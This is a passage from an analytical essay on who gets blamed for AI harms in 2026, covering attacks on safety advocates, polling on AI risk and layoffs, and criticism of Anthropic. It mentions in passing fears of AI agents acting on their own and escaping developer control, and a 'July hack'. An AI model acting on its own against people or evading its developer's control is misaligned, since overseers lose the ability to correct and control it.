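- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups affiliated with the AI industry;
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors;
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this political work.

Some of the busiest critics, such as Brian Roemmele and the health commentator Mike Adams, had no known ties to the industry. A few on the left, including Jim Stewartson, dismissed the warnings as companies advertising their products. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk, but he complains that the accusers were doing what they accused the advocates of doing.

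Johnston does not claim to have measured public opinion, and his method cannot show how common the hostile view was, because he chose the accounts for having pushed it. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 accounts discuss AI safety in one week and 1,000 of them are hostile. Only 60 of the hostile accounts have ties to the industry, but those 60 post more than most. A researcher who studies the 50 hostile accounts that post the most might find that 30 of them, or 60% of the sample, have such ties, even though accounts with ties make up only 6% of the hostile accounts and 0.6% of all accounts.

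The choice of accounts also affects how suddenly attacks appear to rise, because accounts picked for joining a backlash in September will almost inevitably show more hostile posts that month. And a rise does not prove coordination, since thousands of people can react separately to the same resignation. The same objection applies to Sacks, who treated a burst of warnings as a sign that someone had organised them. Johnston has better evidence on who took part, because some of the accounts belong to political groups that exist to influence AI policy. His category about liability law is weaker, since someone can hold that opinion without attacking anyone.

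### What the public thought about the danger

The public largely rejected the claim that the danger was a hoax. Pollsters working for Politico surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day before Trump's posts and finishing the day after. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Together they made up 63%, but without the moderate group the total would be 37%.

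A CBS News survey published on 18 September found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That 73% total is higher than Politico's, but a person can be "somewhat concerned" about a possible threat without considering the risk even moderate. The most worried groups in the two surveys were almost the same size.

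Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. This result comes closest to measuring what the public thought of the administration's argument, because the question mentioned the main drawback of such standards. But the question did not mention China, and some people might have answered differently if it had.

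In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October, most voters wanted new AI regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reports that 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, 54% said the same of Congress, and 62% feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

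In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI (67%).

Poll results on the speed of AI development vary considerably with the wording. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026 and found that between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In Quinnipiac's survey, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. When Politico offered a choice between pausing because AI was already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Support for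 caution was therefore much broader than support for the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

### Where the parties differed

Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but many Republicans disagreed with the president about AI, though they had not turned against him over it. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Another 42% were not sure about the policy, and 18% disapproved.

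The table gives the autumn survey results by party. Politico's figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, which is not quite the same as party membership.

| Question | Survey | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, 13–15 September | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development | Politico, 13–15 September | 58% | 44% |
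| Put safety before innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 80% | 73% |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 4% | 40% |
| Want stricter regulation of AI | Reuters/Ipsos, to 5 October | 80% | 61% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, published 8 October | about 75% | about 50% |

The parties differed little on general questions and more on questions about AI's speed or about Trump. Nearly everyone can favour safety over innovation in the abstract, but saying that AI is moving too fast means disagreeing with something the president has said repeatedly. Republicans in the AP-NORC survey were also more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to compete with countries like China, so the administration's main argument may have persuaded some of its supporters or simply matched what they already believed.

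The difference comes mainly from liberals becoming more worried since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

### Did the campaign change anyone's mind?

Forlini suggests that opposition to AI grew after the administration began its campaign, and cites Politico's 63% figure. But that figure comes from a single survey that began before the posts, so it can't show growth. To measure the campaign's effect, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after it.

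Quinnipiac repeated one of its March questions in September. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March release, showed that this view was already becoming more common. So neither the hack nor the argument that followed made much difference to what people expected from AI in their own lives, though they may have changed how people thought about extinction or regulation.

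Many Americans also wanted caution long before Coxon resigned. In a Fox News survey of registered voters reported by Balara (2025), 8 in 10 favoured careful development and 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In an earlier survey, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

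People did pay more attention to AI in September. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggested that AI's importance to the public grew more in one week than in the whole previous year. Coxon and Amodei probably deserve much of the credit. They seem to have made an existing worry more urgent, which could matter more to politicians than a few extra points of agreement.

The surveys do not rule out that the campaign had a more limited effect. Concern might have risen further without it, especially among Republicans. The campaign may also have been aimed mainly at Republican politicians, who have more reason than voters to fear contradicting the president. Some prominent figures on the right still contradicted him, including Stephen Bannon, one of his best-known allies. Bannon wanted the federal government to act on AI, as did the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

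### Concern about AI is not trust in advocates

None of these results measures trust in campaigners, in evaluators such as METR or in effective altruism, or shows whom people blamed for the break-ins. Politico came closest when it asked why AI leaders warn that the technology could kill everyone. About half of respondents thought the leaders genuinely believed the warning, and another 26% thought they were advertising their products by making them sound more powerful or important than they were.

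That result would probably have been worse for the warnings if most people had accepted Sacks's theory of a psychological operation. But the question was about the leaders of AI companies, who sell the technology. People might find a campaigner who has never worked for an AI company more sincere, or they might never have heard of her.

Believing that someone is sincere is also different from trusting them. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. A person could think that Amodei means what he writes and still think he should not be building such systems, which was roughly Coxon's position. This distrust hurts advocates who work at the top of these companies, but it may help those who resign or campaign from outside. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI*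 (2026) again asked about company leaders and not about their critics.

The public's main fear also differs from the advocates' main warning. Asked to choose, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Many advocates worry about both, but Amodei's essay and the July hack were about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who fears criminals using AI may not care whether a model could escape its developer's control.

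Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that anger about AI is much more common than the movement realises. Careful demands, such as asking chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else does, attract a limited number of protesters. Young people who attack the executives directly are far more popular. The article presents this as an opportunity, but the public could also turn on the industry without rewarding the people who had warned about it. The polls are at least as consistent with that possibility as with public admiration for safety advocates.

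### The midterms and after

AI was an issue in the midterm elections of 3 November largely because of data centres, which had become prominent in several major races. Many voters objected to the electricity data centres use and to their effect on nearby neighbourhoods. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 56% of registered voters wanted to limit their construction, including 43% of Republicans. The president's allies attacked effective altruism during the campaign season. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent safety advocate, said that AI was not most people's main concern and shouldn't be.

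The latest survey of Republican views on AI risk ended in early October. The surveys show that a majority of Republicans wanted stricter regulation after three weeks of attacks on people asking for it. They can't show whether that was still true when people voted, or how many votes this support for regulation affected.

The administration's policy moved slightly towards the advocates. Around the beginning of October, Trump announced that several major developers had agreed to follow safety principles voluntarily, including independent audits. The agreements did not specify what would happen to a company that broke them. Still, independent audits make little sense if there is no danger, so Trump had accepted part of what the advocates wanted while he continued to reject their reasons.

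Trump's language did not soften, and by 9 October he was calling anyone who used the term "artificial intelligence" the enemy (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*). He preferred "super intelligence", although his order on the subject binds only government agencies. The remark covered nearly everyone who talks about the technology, including its supporters, so it threatened safety advocates in particular less than the September posts had.

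### Was it scapegoating?

The campaign clearly met half of the test for scapegoating, because it benefited the people doing the blaming. It helped the administration resist regulation and directed attention to the advocates' beliefs when most voters thought the government was neglecting the risks. The other half, that officials blamed the advocates for some harm, is harder to show.

Trump mainly accused safety advocates of inventing a danger, and the break-ins were not the reason for the attacks. He could not consistently blame the advocates for causing a disaster he called imaginary. Calling someone a liar or a fanatic can badly damage her reputation, but it denies her credit for a warning. Most of the campaign did this, so it was an attempt to discredit the advocates and not scapegoating in the strict sense.

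Officials also blamed advocates for a defeat that had not happened, the loss of the race with China. Brooksley Born's opponents had likewise blamed her for a crisis before it happened. If the United States did fall behind, the president could say he had already named the culprits. Until then, nobody can judge whether the blame placed on advocates is proportionate to their role in causing the loss.

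The claim of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres comes closer to scapegoating. Public hostility was a real problem for the administration and the industry, and advocates had contributed to it. But most voters had wanted caution months before Coxon resigned, and people who object to a data centre near their home may be thinking about their electricity bill. Blaming a conspiracy greatly exaggerated the advocates' role and let the administration avoid asking why so many of its own voters were worried.

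The campaign may matter more after a worse incident. It encouraged people to suspect advocates of selfish motives and to believe they have hidden power, which are two of the four conditions that make people likely to blame someone who only gave a warning. People looking for a culprit would already know those stories. An accuser would still need to explain how advocates had caused the harm. Trump would find this especially hard, because voters could accuse him of having told them there was no danger, as the convicted official in L'Aquila had, though he would also have a strong reason to blame someone else.

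## Whom would people blame for mass layoffs?

When the Trump administration attacked safety advocates in September 2026, the dispute was mainly about whether AI could escape human control. Mass layoffs would start a different argument, and the best guide to how it might go is the decline of American factory work. Machines replaced many factory workers, but voters and politicians mostly blamed trade, offshoring and immigration.

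### Who got the blame for lost factory jobs

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *China trade shock* (2025) attributes about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to competition from China. Yet Mutz's *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (2021) found that public discussion in 2018 still attributed lost factory jobs mainly to trade.

In two experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, Mutz also varied whether people attributed job losses to trade or to automation. This affected how much they supported international trade, how upset they were about the losses and whether they thought tariffs could bring the jobs back. People who are wrong about the cause of layoffs may therefore support remedies that can't work. When white Americans attributed even one lost job to trade, their sense of national superiority also increased.

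The workers most exposed to automation seem to have made the same mistake. The 2016 American National Election Studies, a national survey, asked people to describe their work, and about 2,650 gave answers detailed enough to estimate how easily a computer could do their jobs. Workers at higher risk were more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. This held after accounting for education, income, party, imports in the worker's industry and attitudes to other ethnic groups. But only 3 of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. These are correlations, and these workers may have had other reasons to dislike trade.

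Telling people about automation does not seem to change their minds. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which she told people about the jobs that automation might destroy. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that this did not change their opposition to trade and immigration. Zhang, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), added that it did not increase support for policies to prepare workers either. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that people who had lost jobs were easier to persuade, and that their extra support for nationalist policies disappeared once they knew the cause.

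In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue that automation provokes less political backlash than offshoring because offshoring benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, foreign workers, and automation does not. They compare Kroger, a grocery chain, with Carrier, a manufacturer. In 2021 Kroger opened a warehouse in Ohio where more than a thousand robots packed groceries. A union leader complained, but workers did not mobilise and Ohio's politicians did not object. But when Carrier planned to move work abroad from its Indianapolis plant, Donald Trump made the plan a theme of his 2016 campaign.

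McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) summarises a study in which 3,505 Americans read about the loss of 1,000 jobs to automation, offshoring or a bankruptcy. Participants expected politicians to respond to automation and offshoring, but not to bankruptcy. Only offshoring made them more likely to want a leader who would use force or ignore the rules.

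There are other explanations for why automation draws less blame than offshoring. Robots usually replace workers gradually and out of sight, while a factory that moves abroad leaves an empty building. Many voters also benefit from new technology. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, argue that economic nationalists hesitate to restrict industries in which their own country is strong, such as high technology in the United States.

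### Does AI break the pattern?

Researchers have begun to compare AI with offshoring, but they have mostly asked what people want done, not whom they blame. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues gave 6,000 Americans and Canadians scenarios in which generative AI or offshoring changed jobs and prices by different amounts. Respondents, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. Respondents also cared at least as much about prices as about jobs, so cheaper goods might reduce anger over layoffs.

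Some of the same researchers surveyed about 6,000 people on who would win and lose from AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the answers fell into four sets of beliefs. People who saw AI as a threat expected companies to replace workers to save money, and they favoured rules that would delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. These beliefs already tended to follow party lines, which suggests that Republicans and Democrats might blame different people for the same layoffs.

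A larger experiment shows how hard it could be to turn worry about jobs into political action. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician. Among those who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but the optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% did.

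Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had avoided the issue. But their survey came before the events of 2026, and few people had yet seen AI do their own work. They cite another experiment, in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

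AI also has famous owners, unlike warehouse robots. Few Americans could name the company that built Kroger's robots, but many have heard of Sam Altman and Elon Musk. If people need to blame an identifiable group that gains from others' losses, they could blame AI executives and investors. That group is not foreign, so the anger might take a different form from the anger over offshoring.

### Layoffs, missing hires and the labour market in late 2026

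AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026. HRD America reported in December that unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs had fallen by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month.

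The Washington Times (2026) cites an even lower count from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which estimates that AI has eliminated about 12,700 jobs and AI data centres have created 119,900. The two counts cover different periods and may define an AI layoff differently.

The evidence that employers are hiring fewer people is stronger. In November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attributed the gap to reduced hiring and named AI only as a possible cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

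Studies abroad are more mixed. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no clear fall in total staff. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something else, such as a weak economy, may therefore explain part of the American gap.

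Hires that never happen are harder to blame on anyone than dismissals. In an invented example, two companies each employ 100 people in customer service. At one, 15% of the staff leave each year and the company stops replacing them, so after two years it has 72. The other dismisses 28 people in one morning. Both have cut the same number of jobs, but only the second has done something a journalist can report. US law also makes most large employers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which provides a date, a number and a company's name, but they don't have to give notice when they stop hiring.

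A young applicant who never hears back from a company will probably assume that someone better got the job. She may blame AI only after reading about thousands of others like her, and she would then be blaming a general trend rather than that company.

Even when a company names AI as the reason for layoffs, it may not be telling the truth. Critics call such false claims "AI washing". A company that cut jobs because sales fell or because it had hired too many would admit a weakness by saying so. Claiming that AI can now do the work makes it sound efficient, which may please investors, and its managers seem only to be keeping up with technology. In Stone's terms, this turns an intentional story into something closer to an accident.

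Other employers have a reason to understate AI's role in layoffs. A company that has replaced staff with AI may prefer to talk about restructuring, because its customers dislike the idea of AI replacing workers. Some companies may also cut jobs to pay for data centres, in which case AI caused the layoffs even though no AI system does the workers' old jobs. Goldman's count depends on what companies chose to announce, so it could be too high or too low.

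In a survey by the workforce firm Careerminds, reported by The Washington Times, roughly a third of companies that had made AI-focused layoffs had since rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles. Some of these companies may have used AI as an excuse for the layoffs. Others probably believed AI could do the work until their customers complained.

### What polls show about responsibility

Most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expected fewer jobs in a Pew Research Center survey, which made the United States the third most pessimistic country. Many also expect others to get the benefits. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports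 an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow without creating jobs.

People who had lost jobs were less likely to blame AI. In Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025), 73% of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the previous year said AI had nothing to do with the loss, 13% said AI had played a part and 14% were unsure. The sample is small, and the survey dates from summer 2025.

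A year later, Axios' *Youth poll*, a Generation Lab survey of 1,075 people, reported that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. The share could be this high even if AI had replaced few workers, because "someone they knew" covers many people. If 3 in every 1,000 people, at random, had lost a job to AI, and each respondent knew the work history of 100 people, a respondent's chance of knowing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. Respondents were also relying on friends' guesses about why those friends had lost their jobs. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, said that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause".

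Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* asks more directly who should pay. The firm surveyed 6,594 people online on 11 March 2026 and asked them to choose between paired statements. The table shortens the statements and omits the respondents who answered "not sure".

| Preferred statement | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
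| Technology companies should be financially responsible for American jobs that AI eliminates | 55% | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| They should profit as much as the free market allows | 24% | 18% | 24% | 30% |
| Government should help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits companies' profits | 58% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| It should encourage innovation to beat other countries, even if companies profit while eliminating jobs | 20% | 15% | 23% | 24% |

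The wording was arguably loaded. The full first statement says both that companies should not make "unlimited profits" and that they should be responsible for lost jobs, so someone who agreed with only half of it had no good answer. The other statement in that pair mentions profit but none of AI's possible benefits. Both pairs also presuppose that AI eliminates American jobs. Blue Rose tests which messages increase support for Democrats, so it has an interest in finding that economic populism is popular.

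Other answers in the same results suggest that wording matters a lot. Blue Rose found that 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job for any reason. Anyone with the first worry should also have the second, so merely mentioning AI probably made some people more anxious. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term effect on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

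The criticism casts more doubt on the exact figure of 55% than on the general result. The second pair of statements named a drawback on each side, and respondents still preferred help for workers by 38 points. Trump voters, who might be expected to favour the free market, also preferred to make companies responsible. Surveys with plainer questions also found support for helping workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers. In a poll by the progressive group Working Families Power, described in The New Republic, 70% to 80% favoured measures such as mass retraining and benefits for people laid off because of AI.

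Voters may support a tax on AI companies because the companies have the money, without blaming them for the layoffs. But CBS News (2026) found that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and replace human workers. People who think the companies aimed to replace workers will see the harm as deliberate and are likely to blame developers heavily.

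### When the person who warned also builds the product

The best-known warnings about jobs came from executives. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment was still far below that range in November 2026, but the five-year period had more than three years left.

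If unemployment did reach 10%, Amodei would be right, and people could hold that against him. Boisjoly warned about a rocket that his managers decided to launch, whereas Amodei runs a company that sells the AI models he warned about. His forecast would show that he had foreseen the harm, and his job gave him some power over it. Someone who already believed that AI companies wanted to replace workers might remember his warning as a statement of what his company planned to do.

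He could argue in his defence that other companies would probably have built similar models, and that his candour gave governments time to prepare. In the same interview he suggested taxing the money that AI companies make from their models. People might therefore blame him less than an executive who had promised that nobody would lose a job. In Blue Rose's survey, 67% distrusted leaders who said that AI would not cause widespread job losses.

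Few people would blame advocates outside the AI companies for layoffs. But those who had spoken mainly about extinction would get little credit, even though layoffs would support their premise that AI would quickly become able to do most mental work. People would be more likely to remember the unions, economists and executives who had talked about jobs.

Workers might also ask why people who claimed to care about AI's dangers had said so little about their wages. Critics were making that complaint before any mass layoffs. Transformer quotes the Brookings Institution's criticism that discussion of AI safety often put "abstract future scenarios" ahead of harm to marginalised people.

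### Should advocates join forces with workers?

Transformer's article argues that advocates should take up such concerns. It describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office. An AI-generated picture of it showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". The real protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, with signs such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH".

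Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says in the article that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. AI companies have more money than safety advocates, so in his view advocates need allies whose members vote, strike or buy things. He also thinks that job losses and extinction risk have a common cause, a small group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. The campaigner John Sherman calls jobs, children and data centres "side roads" to the same destination. A 2025 poll by Seismic found that extinction ranked last among public concerns about AI in every demographic group, so extinction is a poor basis for a mass movement.

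The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees, fearing that a movement that took on every issue would drop extinction first, because the causes that attract a crowd don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks the advocates' main strengths are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Sherman's experience illustrates the danger. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language.

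The experiments partly support each side. The videos of AI doing people's own work affected their attitudes to AI regulation, so fear for one's job can influence opinions on the kind of policy that safety advocates want. But few of Battiston and colleagues' participants signed a petition, and hearing a politician discuss the subject often made them less willing to sign.

How much an alliance would help AI safety depends on which policies the allies ask for. A limit on how fast developers may train more powerful models could protect jobs and reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A ban on AI in call centres would save jobs but wouldn't affect a dangerous experiment in a laboratory. A tax on AI profits to pay for retraining could work against a slowdown, because the government and the retrained workers would depend on the industry's growth. In Blue Rose's survey, 49% wanted a tax on AI profits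 to pay for protecting workers, while 27% preferred a tax on very large fortunes.

Timing matters too. An advocate who had worked with a union before the layoffs could point to that work. If she instead started the week after a million people lost their jobs, critics could say she was using them to get attention for her real cause.

### The likely culprits

Employers are the obvious target for people who lose their jobs, since they decide whom to lay off. Gallup found that only 27% of Americans, and 20% of adults under 30, trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. But anger at thousands of separate employers is hard to turn into a political campaign, and news coverage may direct it elsewhere. When General Motors announced plant closures, some outlets focused on the company's savings and others on Trump's promises to save American jobs (Brutger and Guisinger, 2021). Canadian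 newspapers covered the backlash against Canadian governments.

Developers are easier to campaign against because there are few of them and their leaders are rich and famous. Blue Rose found that 64% of Americans thought the country was "rigged for the elite". *What is Work For?* (2026) found that British workers who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were also more likely to call the system rigged. Developers can reply that they only sold a tool and that employers chose how to use it. People in Carro and Lagnado's experiments blamed developers heavily for the imaginary bank robbery, but in a layoff the employer decides to dismiss the worker.

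The government would probably also get a large share of the blame. Two-thirds of the people CBS News surveyed in May doubted that its policies would ensure appropriate use of AI, and 79% of Blue Rose's respondents were concerned that it had no plan to protect workers. Voters punish incumbents for rising unemployment, and Trump has opposed slowing AI down, so he would have a strong motive to blame someone else.

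Immigrants are a familiar target. Zhang's experiments suggest that people who already oppose immigration would continue to oppose it even if they knew that AI had taken the jobs. But many of the workers exposed to AI live in places where people may be less willing to blame immigrants. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) found that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 61% of Democrats worried about AI taking a job in their household, compared with 47% of Republicans. In white-collar industries, those who blame immigrants would probably single out skilled foreign workers on temporary visas.

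Blaming a foreign rival would be harder while most of the best-known AI companies are American, but that would change if employers replaced staff with Chinese models. Chaudoin and Mangini found that people wanted more restrictions on labour-saving technology when they heard it was made abroad. If Chinese models were replacing workers, a president could condemn the layoffs without criticising American developers, and could even cite the layoffs as a reason to help those developers grow.

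People are least likely to blame safety advocates for jobs lost to AI. Advocates don't lay anyone off or sell the systems, and they have mostly asked for slower AI development. A critic might say that their talk of superhuman machines persuaded employers to cut staff too early, but would have to explain why employers listened to that talk and ignored the rest of what advocates said.

AI safety advocates would be much more exposed to blame if they won a slowdown and people lost jobs because of it. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in construction tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. If a new safety rule stopped some of that building, contractors would dismiss people at known sites and dates, and could blame the rule and the advocates who had campaigned for it. Jobs that the rule saved elsewhere would be as hard to see as the jobs that employers now don't create because of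 AI.

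## Which charges against safety advocates have substance?

Deserved blame isn't scapegoating, so each accusation against safety advocates should be checked separately. Critics make five main charges: that people worried about AI built the companies now racing to develop it, that their warnings are marketing, that safety measures do harm, that talk of extinction leads to violence, and that advocates have repeatedly raised false alarms. Most of these charges fit some advocates much better than others, because a laboratory's chief executive and a campaigner protesting outside may give the same warnings about extinction but have done very different things.

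### Did worried people build what they feared?

Several people who feared advanced AI joined OpenAI in its early years, including Dario Amodei, who left with a group of colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj, a blogger who joined effective altruism around 2013, argues that such people supplied much of what the industry needed. Amodei and Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people would rate highly. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned language models into useful assistants that companies could sell.

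People from the same movement also worked on scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as developers add computing power and data. Those predictions made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer to train one language model. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to move more gradually.

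*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a dangerous race and eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei therefore seems to have tried to prevent a race while doing some of the work that made one possible.

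Anthropic argues that someone will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better for some of the leading developers to care about safety. A company with the most capable models can study dangers that weaker models don't show, put pressure on rivals to copy its precautions, and speak to governments with more authority than an outsider. On this reasoning, stopping alone would hand Anthropic's lead to someone less careful, perhaps in China.

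The strength of that defence depends on what would have happened without the company. Suppose Anthropic's work brought dangerous AI forward by 12 months. If rivals would have hired the same researchers and caused 10 months of that speed-up anyway, Anthropic is responsible for only 2 months, and its safety research could well be worth that. If rivals would have caused only 2 months of it, Anthropic is responsible for the other 10.

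henryaj admits that nobody knows the real figures, but points out that few others seemed eager to spend millions of dollars on training language models when OpenAI began to do so. The charge is therefore strongest for the years before 2021. It is weaker for today, when many companies would carry on if Anthropic closed. Anthropic also had a version of Claude in private testing before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it passed up a chance to start the chatbot boom itself.

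The forum post *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* goes further, arguing that the rapid scaling at OpenAI and the founding of a competitor each shortened the time available so much that no later safety work could compensate. It describes itself as "not a balanced analysis", and its conclusion depends partly on a belief that nobody can make such powerful AI safe, in time or ever. Someone who thinks the safety research could succeed would weigh the same history differently.

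The most prominent attack on Anthropic came from safety advocates. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of a "reckless attempt to amass power". Anthropic went public the next day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, and that over 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

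The Center made three specific allegations against Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. It said the company warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as one of its main advantages. It also said that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development even if nobody else paused, in February 2026, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

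The signers include Nate Soares, who wants a halt to the most advanced AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who doubts that AI will exterminate anyone, also signed. They can't all think Anthropic is bringing extinction closer, but they agree that its conduct contradicts its words. That complaint has substance because a company that asks people to trust it for its safety pledges loses some of its claim to that trust when it weakens those pledges.

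Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a retreat that went beyond Anthropic. But the argument that rivals would go ahead anyway could justify almost any step that a competitor was about to take.

Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, calls this argument "the Anthropic Defense" and expects it to fail after a disaster. In *Holly's basilisk*, she predicts that a warning shot big enough to stop AI development would also turn the public against the people who had built it. She imagines "the Berkeley trials", modelled on the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, and tells laboratory leaders and staff that they would probably go to jail. She says the companies have been supplying evidence against themselves by describing the danger while continuing to build AI. She also calls it "ghastly" to hope for deaths that would make an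 advocate's job easier.

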